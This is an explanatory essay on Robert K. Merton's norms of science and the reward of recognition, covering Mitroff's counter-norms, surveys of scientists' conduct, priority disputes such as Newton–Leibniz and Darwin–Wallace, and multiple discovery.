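# Merton's norms of science and the ethics of credit for small steps in collaborative research

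## Merton's four norms and recognition as the scientist's reward

Merton's norms of science are four rules of conduct that the American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1910–2003) described in a short 1942 essay. They require scientists to judge claims by impersonal standards, share their findings, answer to one another for their honesty, and accept claims only after examining the evidence. In the same essay, Merton explained that scientists who give their findings away keep only the recognition for them. Because much research is now done in teams and by small steps, many people have a claim to recognition for a single result. People who argue about how much each person deserves usually start, knowingly or not, from the exchange of findings for recognition that Merton described.

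### Who Merton was and why he wrote

Merton was born Meyer Schkolnick to Jewish immigrants from Eastern Europe and grew up in South Philadelphia. *Robert K. Merton*, Calhoun's (2003) obituary for the American Sociological Association, traces his later name to a teenage career as a magician. Merton studied at Temple and then at Harvard, where he trained with sociologists and the historian of science George Sarton. He taught for most of his life at Columbia University. He coined the phrases "role model" and "self-fulfilling prophecy". His National Medal of Science citation, published by the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation, credits him with founding the sociology of science.

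Merton's doctoral work examined how science won public esteem in seventeenth-century England. Events in Germany then turned his attention to how science could lose it. The Nazi government drove Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists out of the universities, and in December 1937 Merton gave a conference paper, "Science and the Social Order", on the conditions under which a society supports or suppresses research. The sociologist Norman Storer, who edited Merton's collected papers, finds in it the first allusions to the "norms of pure science". Enebakk (2007) points out in *The Three Merton Theses* that Merton named impersonality, intellectual honesty, integrity, disinterestedness and organized skepticism. He did not yet include common ownership of findings, the idea on which he later based his theory of reward.

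Merton added the norm of communism in 1942. Since his earlier account of the norms, the British physicist and Marxist J. D. Bernal had published *The Social Function of Science*, which included the sentence "In its endeavour, science is communism", and Merton had reviewed the book favourably. Enebakk sees Bernal's influence in the new norm, and Merton's footnotes support this reading, since they cite Bernal just where Merton introduces the norm.

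Merton (1942) opened *The Normative Structure of Science* with the political threat to science. "Local contagions of anti-intellectualism threaten to become epidemic," he wrote, and scientists who had thought of themselves as independent of society now had to explain their purpose. The essay got its familiar title only in a 1973 reprint. Turner (2007), in *Scientific Norms/Counternorms*, gives the original title as "A Note on Science and Democracy", while the reprint gives "Science and Technology in a Democratic Order"; both refer to democracy. Merton provisionally assumed that science develops most fully in a democratic order, but he immediately conceded that the Medici, Louis XIV and Peter the Great had all founded or sponsored scientific academies.

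According to Turner (2007), in *Merton's \`Norms' in Political and Intellectual Context*, Merton was also arguing against the view on the Left that science could serve as a model for society as a whole. Merton replied that science has a special ethos, already polices itself intensely, and needs protection from some of the demands that a democracy might make. Turner calls this a liberal argument in the language of the Left.

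### What Merton meant by a norm

Sociologists use "institution" to mean a settled pattern of activity with its own purpose and rules, such as medicine or law. A norm is a rule of conduct that an institution's members hold binding on one another and back with approval or blame. Merton called the values and norms of science its ethos, a "complex of values and norms which is held to be binding" on the scientist. Older scientists teach the rules by instruction and example, colleagues enforce them with sanctions, and individuals absorb them, to varying degrees, as conscience.

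Merton inferred this unwritten code from what scientists habitually do, from their many writings on the scientific spirit, and from their indignation when somebody breaks a rule. Such indignation can show that a rule is in force even among people who often break it.

Merton explained why science should have these particular rules by starting from its goal, which he took to be extending certified knowledge. By this he meant statements of regularities that observation has confirmed and that are logically consistent with one another. Such statements are in effect predictions. The two technical norms require adequate evidence, without which the predictions will not go on being true, and logical consistency, without which they will not form a system. The moral norms, Merton said, derive from the goal and the methods together. They govern how scientists treat claims, findings and colleagues, so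 that the group accepts results on the evidence and the stock of accepted results can grow. He added that scientists follow the moral norms partly because they work, but also because they believe them to be right.

For each norm, Merton offers a reason to think that science would go worse without it. This falls short of deriving the norm, since some other rule might do the same job. Nor does a benefit to science as a whole give individual scientists a reason to comply when breaking the rule would benefit them. Hillmert (2021), in *The “Normative Structure” of Social Science*, reports a further complaint, that Merton's arguments can apply either to norms about knowledge or to norms about social conduct. The problem of the individual's reasons is more important here, and Merton's answer to it relies partly on policing scientists' conduct and partly on rewarding them.

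Readers also disagree about whether Merton was describing scientists or instructing them. In *Merton Redux*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the sociologists Natalie Aviles and Janet Vertesi recall that critics from the 1970s onward attacked the norms as a false description after finding secretive scientists in real laboratories. Aviles and Vertesi read the norms as a prescription for protecting science from an authoritarian state. Merton's text supports something between the two. He was reporting rules that he believed scientists hold, an empirical claim that later researchers could ask scientists about in surveys.

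### The four norms

**Universalism** requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria: whether it agrees with observation and with what they already know. The race, nationality, religion or class of the person making it is irrelevant. Merton observed that no Nuremberg decree could invalidate the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber was a German chemist of Jewish descent, and the Nuremberg laws of 1935 had stripped German Jews of their citizenship.

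A page later, Merton lists Haber among the ninety-three German scientists and scholars behind a manifesto of 1914, which set off a quarrel in which learned men on both sides of the war accused enemy colleagues of bias, dishonesty and incompetence. Merton did not think this counted against universalism. He argued that people who condemn nationalist bias are affirming the norm, since the bias is a fault only by that standard and would otherwise pass for patriotism. He has a point, but his argument makes universalism hard to refute. Obedience to the norm and condemnation of breaches both count as evidence for it, so the evidence against it would have to be a breach that nobody minded.

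Universalism applies to scientific careers as well as scientific claims. Merton argued that excluding people for anything other than incompetence wastes talent and so holds back knowledge. He recalled that when the Royal Society was inclined to keep out John Graunt, a tradesman who did pioneering work on population statistics, Charles II told it to admit any more such tradesmen it could find. As Hillmert notes, universalism in this form is not primarily a matter of justice. Merton's objection is that exclusion harms science, so an argument about what science owes the excluded person needs a further premise.

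**Communism**, which Merton placed in quotation marks, means that findings belong to the community. Every discovery draws on the work of past and present colleagues, so the discoverer's share in it is small. Boyle's law carries Boyle's name, but neither he nor his heirs gained an exclusive right to use it. Because findings are owned in common, scientists have a duty to publish them, and secrecy violates the norm.

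Merton's example was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist who left important discoveries unpublished. Colleagues might admire his talent and even his modesty, but the modesty was, in Merton's words, "seriously misplaced". He quoted the novelist Aldous Huxley's verdict that such a man is "selfish and anti-social". Merton wanted to show that scientists disapprove of withholding results even when the scientist doesn't profit from it, and Cavendish is a well-chosen example because he gained nothing by his silence.

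The norm conflicted with property law. Merton cited an 1897 American court decision which held that an invention is the inventor's "absolute property" and that he may withhold knowledge of it from the public. Merton noted that some scientists had begun patenting their work to make sure that the public could use it.

**Disinterestedness** has the most misleading name of the four norms, because Merton did not claim that scientists are selfless. He thought science was distinguished by "institutional control of a wide range of motives", not by any special motive, such as the passion for knowledge, idle curiosity or concern for humanity that observers had credited to scientists. A scientist may want fame, promotion or the cure of a disease, but the institution rewards serving knowledge and punishes serving oneself at its expense. Ambitious and selfless scientists therefore have reason to behave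 in much the same way.

Merton's evidence was the "virtual absence of fraud in the annals of science". He preferred to explain this by the nature of the work, since he knew of no satisfactory evidence that research attracts especially honest people. Scientists gain little from false claims because other experts can check their results and have every incentive to do so. Physicians and lawyers, by contrast, deal with clients who cannot judge what they are told. Control by peers weakens when scientists bypass them and address the lay public, and Merton thought this was how totalitarian spokesmen could use the prestige of science to support their theories of race.

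Merton's argument is stronger than his evidence, because he gave no count of frauds, and few recorded frauds could also mean that most went unnoticed. He later qualified the picture. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), he cited his 1957 work for the view that an extreme emphasis on originality can become "pathogenic", leading some scientists to fake evidence, hoard their data or fail to acknowledge predecessors.

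**Organized skepticism** asks scientists to suspend judgment on a claim and examine it by evidence and logic before they accept it. Merton gave this norm the least space because he had discussed it in the 1937 paper, and he focused on the conflict it causes. Scientists ask factual questions about matters that churches, governments and businesses prefer to treat as settled. He thought resistance from organized religion had become less significant than resistance from political and economic groups. The resistance often expressed a vague fear that skepticism threatened the existing distribution of power, rather than an objection to a particular discovery.

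The initials of the four norms later supplied the acronym CUDOS, a pun on *kudos*, the Greek word for glory. In 1952 the sociologist Bernard Barber replaced "communism" with "communality", which Merton connected with the anti-communist campaigns of Senator Joseph McCarthy's time. Many later writers prefer "communalism". The physicist John Ziman proposed originality as a further norm, and Turner notes that the O stands for originality in many recent explanations of the acronym. This revision is now so common that Metapsychology's review of Ziman's book *Real Science* attributes all five norms to Merton. In 1942 Merton wrote of an "institutional accent on originality" to explain what scientists receive recognition for, but he did not list originality among the norms.

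### Recognition as the only property

Merton links the norms to the reward in a few sentences on communism, the norm that scientific findings belong to everyone. Because findings are common property, the scientist's claim to intellectual property "is limited to that of recognition and esteem". Provided that the institution works with "a modicum of efficiency", this esteem is "roughly commensurate with the significance of the increments brought to the common fund", so smaller contributions should earn less of it.

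Merton offered no way to measure an increment of knowledge, and in 1942 he gave no evidence that esteem follows contribution. Much of his later work concerned cases where it does not, above all the Matthew effect, his name for the tendency of well-known scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for the same work.

Merton put the oddity of this arrangement most clearly in the 1988 paper, where he wrote that in science "one's private property is established by giving its substance away". Unlike a farmer, who loses a field by giving it away, a scientist comes to own a theorem, in the only sense available, by publishing it, because colleagues cannot recognise work kept in a drawer. Recognition thus gives the individual a reason to obey the norm of communism, which the good of science alone did not supply. Merton and the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had traced this bargain to Henry Oldenburg,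 who edited the Royal Society's new journal in the seventeenth century and persuaded secretive investigators to publish by guaranteeing them the honour of their discoveries.

Scientists who use a published result must credit its author, because that credit is the only thing the author still owns. Failing to give it is plagiarism. Merton took footnotes seriously because a citation both directs readers to the source and gives its author a "pellet of peer recognition". Larger rewards include medals, named professorships, the Nobel Prize and, highest of all, having an era named after the scientist, as with Newton and Darwin. Peer esteem also leads to income, promotion and access to laboratories, so recognition is useful even to scientists who are indifferent to praise. Recognition can fade once an idea becomes common knowledge and people use it without naming its author, which Merton called "obliteration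 by incorporation".

### Credit, priority and intermediate results

This reward is usually called *credit*, meaning recognition by others that a person contributed to a result, with the jobs, money and esteem that follow. The *priority rule* is the practice of giving credit for a result to whoever makes it public first. Merton regarded scientists' concern with priority as a "normal" response to their situation. If recognition is the only property they can hold in a discovery, and it goes to the originator, they will care a great deal about being first. In 1957 he based a full account of priority disputes on this observation.

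The priority rule is hard to reconcile with the idea that esteem should match contribution. Suppose two chemists independently work out the same reaction with equal skill and labour, and one publishes a month before the other. Under a strict priority rule, the first to publish receives all the credit. A defender of the rule can reply that the second paper added nothing to the common fund of knowledge, since the result was already in it. This is correct on Merton's wording, because he tied esteem to the increment and did not mention effort or merit. But his account describes how the institution works and does not settle whether the rule is fair to the second chemist.

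Most discoveries come in stages, which creates a further difficulty. An *intermediate result* is a publishable result that its author expects to use in reaching a further one, such as a lemma on the way to a theorem or a purified protein on the way to its structure. The philosopher Remco Heesen, in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, models scientists as seeking as much credit as they can get and asks whether they would still share their work. The online essay *Openness Norms in AGI Development* summarises his definition of an intermediate stage as any stage of a project whose completion yields something publishable, and so some credit. A mathematician who has proved the lemma can publish it now and collect that credit, but then every rival can start from the same point. She can also keep it to herself while she tries to prove the theorem, at the risk that somebody else publishes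 both. Under Merton's norm, she should publish, but the credit that is supposed to motivate her to follow the norm also gives her a reason to wait.

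## Whether scientists hold and follow the norms

A mathematician who keeps a lemma to herself breaks Merton's norm of communism, but she may still believe that scientists ought to share their findings. Scientists can also obey a norm without endorsing it, for example because they hope for credit. Critics of Merton often fail to distinguish whether scientists endorse the norms, whether they obey them, and whether the norms explain how science works. The claim about explanation is the most demanding, because it requires both that the norms influence what scientists do and that knowledge grows as a result. Harriet Zuckerman, Merton's collaborator, wrote that norms "are, of course, not behavior" but standards by which people judge behaviour. Bray and von Storch (2014) use her remark to introduce their survey in *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists*.

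### Mitroff's moon scientists

Much of the case against the norms rests on interviews that Ian Mitroff held during the Apollo programme. For *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), he interviewed 42 eminent scientists who studied the lunar rocks, speaking to each of them four times between missions. He wanted to know whether some had committed themselves to a theory of the moon before Apollo 11 and would cling to it regardless of the evidence from the rocks.

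The scientists repeatedly named the same three colleagues as the most committed. They also ranked these three among the most outstanding scientists in the programme, and saw virtually no shift in their positions over three years. When Mitroff raised the idea of the dispassionate, unbiased observer, nearly everyone laughed at it. *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* quotes at length an interview in which one of them told him, "The disinterested scientist is a myth," and doubted that such a person would be worth much as a scientist.

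Mitroff concluded that science has a second set of norms, which he called counter-norms. Gilmore (2023), in *Scientific norms and counter-norms*, reproduces most of his pairs. Mitroff paired universalism with *particularism*, under which the reception of a claim depends largely on who makes it. He paired communism with *solitariness*, which gives discoverers control over their discoveries and makes secrecy "a necessary moral act". He paired disinterestedness with *interestedness*, the expectation that scientists will serve their circle of close colleagues. He paired organized skepticism with *organized dogmatism*, which Bray and von Storch illustrate with a scientist whose career depends on a particular premise being true. He also took the norm of emotional neutrality from Bernard Barber's 1952 book and paired it with *emotional commitment*.

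Mitroff argued that science needs the counter-norms too. Commitment gives researchers the energy to finish long projects and to fight the bureaucracy that keeps them from their data. It also gives each side of a question its advocates, and one scientist said that without bias many of the arguments would never be heard. Particularism saves time, since nobody can check every paper and most people read work by colleagues they have learned to trust. But Mitroff did not want the counter-norms to take over. In a passage that Davis (2007) quotes, he wrote that "each norm is restrained" and that science would probably collapse if any were not.

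Mitroff's evidence on commitment is vivid, but it comes from an unusual field. One of the scientists he studied warned him that lunar physics was not typical, because theorists had dominated it while nobody could do experiments on the moon. Mitroff also granted that many of the reasons he heard for commitment might be rationalizations.

Commitment to a theory breaks none of Merton's four norms, since disinterestedness allows scientists to have any motive. The scientists Mitroff studied would gather all the evidence they could for their own theories, but they would not cheat. Mitroff described science as a heated contest in which each man tests his discoveries against another's. This fairly describes organized skepticism, since rivals can doubt a theory even when its author doesn't.

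Secrecy is more serious because it does conflict with communism. In *Norms and ideology in science*, the sociologist Mulkay lists three benefits that Mitroff found in it. Scientists who keep quiet avoid disruptive disputes over priority, and they can check their results without losing credit for them. When rivals try to steal the work, the attempt also confirms its value and motivates the scientists to continue. These are reasons to delay sharing results, but none of them would excuse Cavendish's silence.

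Merton had already allowed for some of this in a 1968 lecture, *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (Merton 1970), which described "ambivalent precepts" in science. One of them requires scientists to make new knowledge available as soon as possible without rushing into print. Mitroff presented his counter-norms as support for this idea of ambivalence. If both men are right, scientists agree that they must publish but disagree about how long they may wait.

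### What scientists report about themselves and each other

Interviews with 42 people cannot show how common an attitude is, so survey researchers write statements describing conduct under each norm or counter-norm and ask large numbers of scientists how far they subscribe to them. For *Normative dissonance in science* (2007), Melissa Anderson, Brian Martinson and Raymond De Vries surveyed 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists who held grants from the US National Institutes of Health. As BITSS's *How closely do we conform to Merton's norms?* explains, they asked each scientist how far they agreed with the norms, how far they followed them, and how far they thought other scientists followed them.

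The answers differed sharply, most of all between the ideals scientists professed and the way they thought their colleagues typically behaved. On average, respondents saw other scientists' behaviour as closer to the counter-norms than to the norms, and they reported more counter-normative behaviour in fields they considered competitive. In an earlier survey, *Normative orientations of university faculty and doctoral students*, Anderson also found that respondents strongly supported the norms but often saw counter-normative behaviour in their own departments.

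Part of the gap probably comes from self-flattery. In a large sample, scientists who describe scientists in general accurately should, on average, describe themselves in much the same way. *Bounded research ethicality*, a 2024 study, gave researchers the Swedish Research Council's description of good practice and asked how well they followed it compared with others in their field. They rated themselves above their colleagues, and their field above other fields. Necker (2014) describes a similar pattern in a survey of economists at a 1998 conference. Of those who answered, 4.5% admitted falsifying data, while respondents believed that 5–7% of the research in the top thirty journals was falsified. The difference is small, and it compares a share of people with a share of papers, but the economists who ran the survey attributed it to the "Muhammad Ali effect", people's tendency to think they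 are better than others.

Scientists may also judge their colleagues too harshly. *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* (2023) found that, in every discipline, more researchers said they had ever posted data or code online than their colleagues estimated. Bad conduct is more memorable than good conduct, and one offender can have many witnesses. If only one scientist in ten hid results and everyone knew twenty other scientists, chosen at random, about 88% of scientists would know at least one who hid results.

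Even so, some of the gap between scientists' ideals and their behavior is probably real, because they have reasons to depart from those ideals. For *The Evaluation Gap in Astronomy*, Heuritsch (2021) interviewed 19 astronomers who wanted to advance knowledge but needed enough papers and citations to keep their jobs. Some split one piece of work into several papers or chose projects that would be easy to publish. They still held to their idea of good research and tried to compromise it as little as they could.

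Scientists support the norm of sharing but make an exception for work they have not yet published. Bray and von Storch surveyed climate scientists in 2013 and received 286 usable replies, from about 7% of those they contacted. Most respondents thought it unacceptable to hide information that other scientists might need, and most wanted colleagues to have free access to data once the first findings were out. But their opinions varied widely on whether scientists may keep initial findings secret to make sure of full credit, and on how important it is to protect one's own scientific property.

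Bruce Macfarlane and Ming Cheng had found a similar mixture among British academics in 2008. Bray and von Storch report that the respondents in that study substantially supported the norm of communism and also felt strongly about protecting individual property rights. Among the natural scientists, 21% agreed that they were secretive about work in progress, which was not significantly different from the share in other disciplines. Disinterestedness was the least popular norm in the survey, and 42% of respondents linked their research to funding opportunities.

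A much larger survey has since compared the norms with researchers' conduct. In *Why researchers cut corners*, Brooker (2026) analysed late 2024 replies from 3,050 researchers, most of them in Europe. He asked them how often researchers in their field *should* behave in various ways, on a scale from 1 for "never" to 5 for "always". Organized skepticism averaged 4.72, universalism 4.08 and communism 3.98. Taken literally, the communism score means that respondents on average thought researchers should share "often", which leaves room for exceptions.

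Brooker did not treat disinterestedness as a separate norm because the answers about it were not consistent enough. The answers on the other three norms were only loosely consistent. Their scores on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to related questions agree, ranged from 0.48 to 0.59, where 1 would be perfect consistency. Merton's categories may not match the way working researchers divide up their duties.

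Brooker also asked about questionable practices, meaning conduct that falls short of fraud, such as citing papers without reading them or presenting a surprise finding as a prediction. Of the respondents, 28.7% admitted doing at least one of these things often or always in the previous three years. Researchers who were one standard deviation more committed to universalism or organized skepticism reported about 0.15 standard deviations less questionable conduct. The figure for communism was only 0.04. Pressure to publish was associated with more questionable conduct, and the size of that association, 0.12, was similar to those for universalism and organized skepticism.

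These associations suggest that the norms influence conduct, but only weakly. The influence could also run the other way, since researchers who cut corners may come to think less of the norms. The tiny figure for communism is weak evidence of whether that norm encourages sharing, because only one of Brooker's twenty-four practices concerned withholding data or code.

### Norms as a vocabulary of justification

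In 1970, before most of these surveys, Barry Barnes and R. G. A. Dolby raised a more radical objection, arguing that the rules scientists profess are a poor guide to the rules that govern their research. Yet Storer notes that two years later Barnes still called Merton's approach "the only maturely developed framework" for studying science sociologically. Mulkay took the objection further in 1976 and used it against Mitroff as well as Merton.

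Mulkay argued that a group has institutionalised a norm only if it regularly rewards people for conforming. Scientists give recognition for published findings, which they judge mainly by quality and usefulness. The impersonal style of research papers hides whether an author was open or secretive, detached or fanatical. Colleagues who do know may disapprove, but they would harm their own work if they refused to use a good result because of how somebody got it. Mulkay concluded that scientists reward neither Merton's norms nor Mitroff's counter-norms, and that both men had recorded a stock of phrases from which scientists choose whatever justifies their conduct at the time.

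His best example is the discovery of pulsars, stars that send out regular pulses of radio waves. When radio astronomers at Cambridge announced the first ones in 1968, competitors accused them of delaying publication and of releasing too little data for anyone else to follow up. The Cambridge group replied that scientists may withhold information that would let others get ahead of them, that they had needed time to check the results, and that a research student deserved protection for her first achievement. They also wanted to keep the press from misrepresenting the discovery. Some denied any undue delay. Six years later, two members of the group received a Nobel Prize, partly for this work.

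Mulkay thought scientists choose their words with particular care when they speak to outsiders. Drawing on histories of American science, he described how researchers since the late nineteenth century had sought public money while resisting public control. They told politicians that science was impartial, that scientists policed themselves, and that outside interference would damage their work. After the Second World War they won much of what they wanted and even wrote most of the rules for spending federal research money. Mulkay saw Merton's norms as the ideology of this campaign, meaning a partial picture of science that served scientists' interests.

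Merton's 1942 essay contains a reply to this kind of criticism, which is that people who are indignant at a breach assume there is a rule. The pulsar dispute supports him up to a point. The competitors' complaint made sense only if scientists ought to share, and those at Cambridge who denied any undue delay accepted that it would have been wrong. Scientists also could not use the norms to defend themselves to one another if nobody believed in them, because a justification has to appeal to something its audience already accepts.

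But this reply proves less than Merton needed. If indignation is enough to establish a norm, it can establish counter-norms too, since scientists also resent a rival who seizes on a student's half-finished discovery. The norms still differ from the counter-norms, because the people who withheld their findings were the ones who had to explain themselves. Surveys also support this difference. Bray and von Storch quote Anderson and her colleagues as finding that support for the counter-norms "was much lower than for norms". So Merton has a good answer to the claim that scientists do not hold the norms, but his reply does not address the charge that they often break them. A rule that people invoke in quarrels may also do little to advance knowledge.

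Mulkay's explanation, that scientists respond to rewards for useful findings, is also incomplete. He says that scientists can establish a conclusive claim to credit only by publishing under their own names, so the reward system enforces the core of Merton's norm of communism. It is much less effective at enforcing prompt or complete disclosure. The Cambridge astronomers had to publish to win their prize, but they won it despite accusations of secrecy.

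## Why scientists fight over who was first

Scientists can claim credit for a result they publish only if nobody else had it earlier. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*, his 1957 presidential address to the American Sociological Society, Merton asked why people who give their findings away fight so bitterly over who had them first. He worked towards his answer by ruling out simpler ones.

### From quarrels to a broken norm

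Merton began by noting how common these quarrels are. Galileo, Descartes, Pascal, Huygens, Leibniz, Laplace, Davy and Faraday all fought for priority. Newton's case is the most notorious. As Merton recounted in his 1968 lecture, Newton drafted at least twelve versions of a defence of his claim to have invented calculus before Leibniz. As president of the Royal Society, he appointed a committee to judge the dispute and packed it with his supporters. He then wrote an anonymous preface to the second published report on the controversy, observing that nobody is a proper witness in his own cause.

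*Multiple discovery* occurs when two or more people or teams make a discovery independently. Merton thought it was only the occasion for disputes over who was first, not their cause, since scientists can also accept it peacefully. When Otto Hahn beat Bertram Boltwood to the discovery of mesothorium, a radioactive substance, Boltwood remarked only that he had almost been there himself.

Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber later examined 264 multiple discoveries. Of the 36 from before 1700, 92% had led to an intense conflict over priority. The figure was 72% for the eighteenth century, 59% for the second half of the nineteenth and 33% for the first half of the twentieth. Merton suggested that scientists had learned to expect parallel discoveries and so had become slower to suspect theft. Some of the decline may reflect gaps in the records, because historians can easily miss a seventeenth-century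 multiple discovery that nobody quarrelled over.

Many scientists are vain, but vanity does not explain why people who seldom assert themselves do so over priority. Henry Cavendish, who left important results unpublished, and James Watt were both mild men, but both became parties to the "Water Controversy" over who had discovered that water is a compound.

Merton's best evidence against egotism as the explanation for these disputes was the behaviour of bystanders. Discoverers often stay out of the argument while friends or unconnected scientists, who have little or nothing to gain, insist that the discoverer was wronged. Merton inferred that these bystanders are angry because someone has violated the norm that scientists must acknowledge whose work they build on. Science values originality because original work advances knowledge. Recognition for originality is therefore a scientist's evidence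 of having done the job, and denying it is an injustice as well as a personal slight.

This argument depends on the bystanders being detached, and they are not always. Merton himself described how colleagues and compatriots take sides and how their group loyalty then makes the quarrel worse. Newton's champions included young mathematicians and astronomers he had gathered around him for that purpose. Even disinterested anger tends to be about plagiarism. It is therefore good evidence that scientists condemn taking credit for someone else's work, but much weaker evidence that they think an honest runner-up deserves nothing.

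### Why small contributions cause large quarrels

The highest reward for originality in science is *eponymy*, the practice of naming things after people. A very few scientists have an era named after them. The next rank is being known as the father of a science, as Auguste Comte is for sociology. Below that, many more scientists have a law, an effect, a constant or a comet named after them. Prizes, seats in academies and a place in the history books rank below eponymy. Most scientists get none of these and are rewarded only with citations by their colleagues.

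Merton noticed that scientists can be just as indignant about losing credit for a minor contribution as for a fundamental one. He suggested that this is because recognition is the only property scientists have in their work. Anyone who denies them recognition for a finding therefore takes everything they own in it, however minor the finding is.

Benjamin Franklin gave another reason in a 1755 letter. The smaller an invention is, he wrote, the more mortifying it is to have a rival dispute the credit for it. Nobody thinks the matter important enough to examine the inventor's proofs, but an inventor who lets it drop may be taken for a thief and, worse, for "a plagiary for trifles". Franklin thought this was worse because people despise a pickpocket who steals halfpence more than a highwayman who robs for gold.

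Franklin pointed out that disputes over credit for small steps can stay unresolved even when the evidence exists, because they hardly matter to anyone who could settle them. Who suggested a useful control experiment matters a great deal to two people, but it doesn't attract committees and historians the way a dispute over the calculus does.

### Humility and Darwin's letters

Scientists who press their claims also face an opposing norm of humility, which requires them to admit how little they have achieved and how much they owe to others. Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants is the most famous expression of this norm. He made it in a letter to Robert Hooke, with whom he had been quarrelling over optics.

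Originality and humility call for opposite behaviour, so scientists who have absorbed both values want recognition and are ashamed of wanting it. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called this ambivalence, and his central example was Charles Darwin. He pointed out that the two values do not strictly contradict each other, since a person can consistently say "'tis a poor thing, but my own".

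Darwin had been working on natural selection for about twenty years when, in June 1858, he received a manuscript from Alfred Russel Wallace that set out much the same theory. The geologist Charles Lyell had warned him two years earlier that this might happen. Darwin had replied that he rather hated the idea of writing for priority, though he would certainly be vexed if anyone published his ideas before he did. Now he told Lyell that all his originality would be "smashed".

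A week later he wrote that he would like to publish a sketch of his views but doubted that he could do so honourably. He would rather burn his whole book than have Wallace think he had behaved badly. He apologised for "a trumpery letter, influenced by trumpery feelings" and promised not to trouble Lyell or the botanist Joseph Hooker about it again. The next day he wrote to Lyell again that it seemed hard to lose his "priority of many years' standing". A few days later he wrote, "It is miserable in me to care at all about priority."

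The letters show a man changing his mind almost daily, though priority was not the only cause of his misery. His infant son died the day before he wrote the last of them. Sigmund Freud recorded a similar conflict in calmer circumstances. When he found that an English author had anticipated much of his essay on Michelangelo's statue of Moses, he first felt regret and only afterwards pleasure at the confirmation. He called his motives "unworthy and puerile".

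Biographers often play down this ambivalence. Merton's rule of thumb was that when a biography describes a scientist as indifferent to priority, a priority dispute is likely to turn up a few pages later. Harvey Cushing, for example, called the surgeon William Halsted "overmodest" and indifferent to priority, yet in a letter about twenty pages later in the same book, Halsted complains that he had anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years. Merton did not count how often his rule fails, so it proves little about scientists in general, but it is a good reason to be wary when scientists say, to a biographer or in a survey, that they do not care about credit.

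Merton thought the shame was largely unnecessary. Scientists are seldom sure of the worth of their own work, and recognition from people they respect reassures them. The biologist T. H. Huxley, who became a Fellow of the Royal Society at 26, wrote that the only use of honours was as an antidote to fits of "the blue devils". But Merton conceded that rewards are "potentially subversive", because scientists can come to want recognition more than they want to advance knowledge.

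Lyell and Hooker made the decision for Darwin. They had papers by Darwin and Wallace read at the Linnean Society in London on 1 July 1858, without asking Wallace, who was in the Malay Archipelago and could not have answered in time. If Wallace had sent his manuscript straight to a journal, a strict priority rule would have given him all the credit. Darwin's claim rested on private documents, including an 1844 essay that Hooker had read. His friends accepted these as proof and credited both men, which suggests that they cared more about independent discovery than about the order of publication.

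### How scientists proved they were first

Few scientists have friends so well placed to vouch for them, and since the seventeenth century they have used other methods to prove when they had an idea. One was to publish the idea as an anagram, which fixed its date and wording while telling rivals almost nothing. In 1676 Hooke published the letters *ceiiinosssttuv*, and two years later he revealed that they spelled *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force", his law of springs. But letters can be rearranged in more than one way, and Johannes Kepler unscrambled Galileo's anagram about Saturn into a statement that Mars had two moons.

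Scientists could also leave a sealed, dated note with an academy and have it opened if a dispute arose. This practice lasted into the twentieth century. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described a race with Georges Bouligand in potential theory that ended in a tie, because Bouligand had given the French Academy his results in a sealed envelope a day before Wiener sent a note for publication.

Anagrams and sealed notes let scientists establish the date of a discovery while keeping it secret, so the community could not use it. The first scientific journals, the *Journal des sçavans* in Paris and the *Philosophical Transactions* in London, both founded in 1665, required scientists to disclose a finding to get a date for it, which made the finding available to others. Robert Boyle constantly feared what he called "philosophical robbery", the theft of ideas from circulating manuscripts. Oldenburg,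 the editor of the *Transactions*, assured him that his papers would be in print within the week and so safe from theft.

Once scientists had precise dates, they could argue about very small intervals. The French astronomer François Arago held that saying two discoveries came at "about the same time" proves nothing, because priority may depend on days, hours or even minutes. Differences that small may depend on the post or on which editor was in the office, so they reveal almost nothing about who was cleverer or worked harder. The runner-up does not always lose everything. In structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, the runner-up's paper gets about a fifth fewer citations.

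### Whether every discovery is a multiple

Arago's minutes matter only if somebody else is about to make the same discovery. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, argued that *singletons*, discoveries that only one person or team makes, are the cases that need explaining, whereas many readers had taken the items on the list as curious exceptions. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that appear to be singletons.

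Part of Merton's evidence came from discoveries that had looked like singletons until historians read somebody's private papers. Other scientists, for example, had unknowingly repeated many of Cavendish's discoveries. Other multiples stay hidden because scientists abandon a project when they learn that someone else has published the result. Scientists also hurry and deposit sealed notes, which would be pointless if nobody else could make the discovery. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments, since it treats singletons as multiples that somebody forestalled.

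Merton thought the thesis still left room for genius. The physicist Lord Kelvin shared at least 32 multiple discoveries with some 30 other scientists, several of them much less eminent. In Merton's view, other scientists would eventually have produced Kelvin's results without him, but it would have taken many of them. A genius is thus the "functional equivalent" of many less talented scientists.

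If this is right, discoverers deserve less credit for the existence of a result than the priority rule gives them, because they mostly make it arrive sooner. On this view, Cavendish's silence delayed science but did not permanently deprive it. But credit should not depend only on what would have happened otherwise. When two people make the same discovery in the same week, science would have had it from either one of them alone. By that test neither deserves any credit, although between them they made the discovery.

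Merton attacked a similar mistake, the idea that all but one of the discoverers in a multiple discovery are superfluous. Having more researchers work on a problem raises the chance that at least one of them will solve it. Suppose that each team has a 30% chance of solving a problem within five years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 51% with two teams, 76% with four and 94% with eight. The fourth team adds about 10 percentage points and the eighth only about 2.5, so at some point another team is not worth its cost. Merton wanted sociologists to work out where that point lies for different kinds of problems, and he feared that funders who tried to eliminate "wasteful duplication" would stop well short of it.

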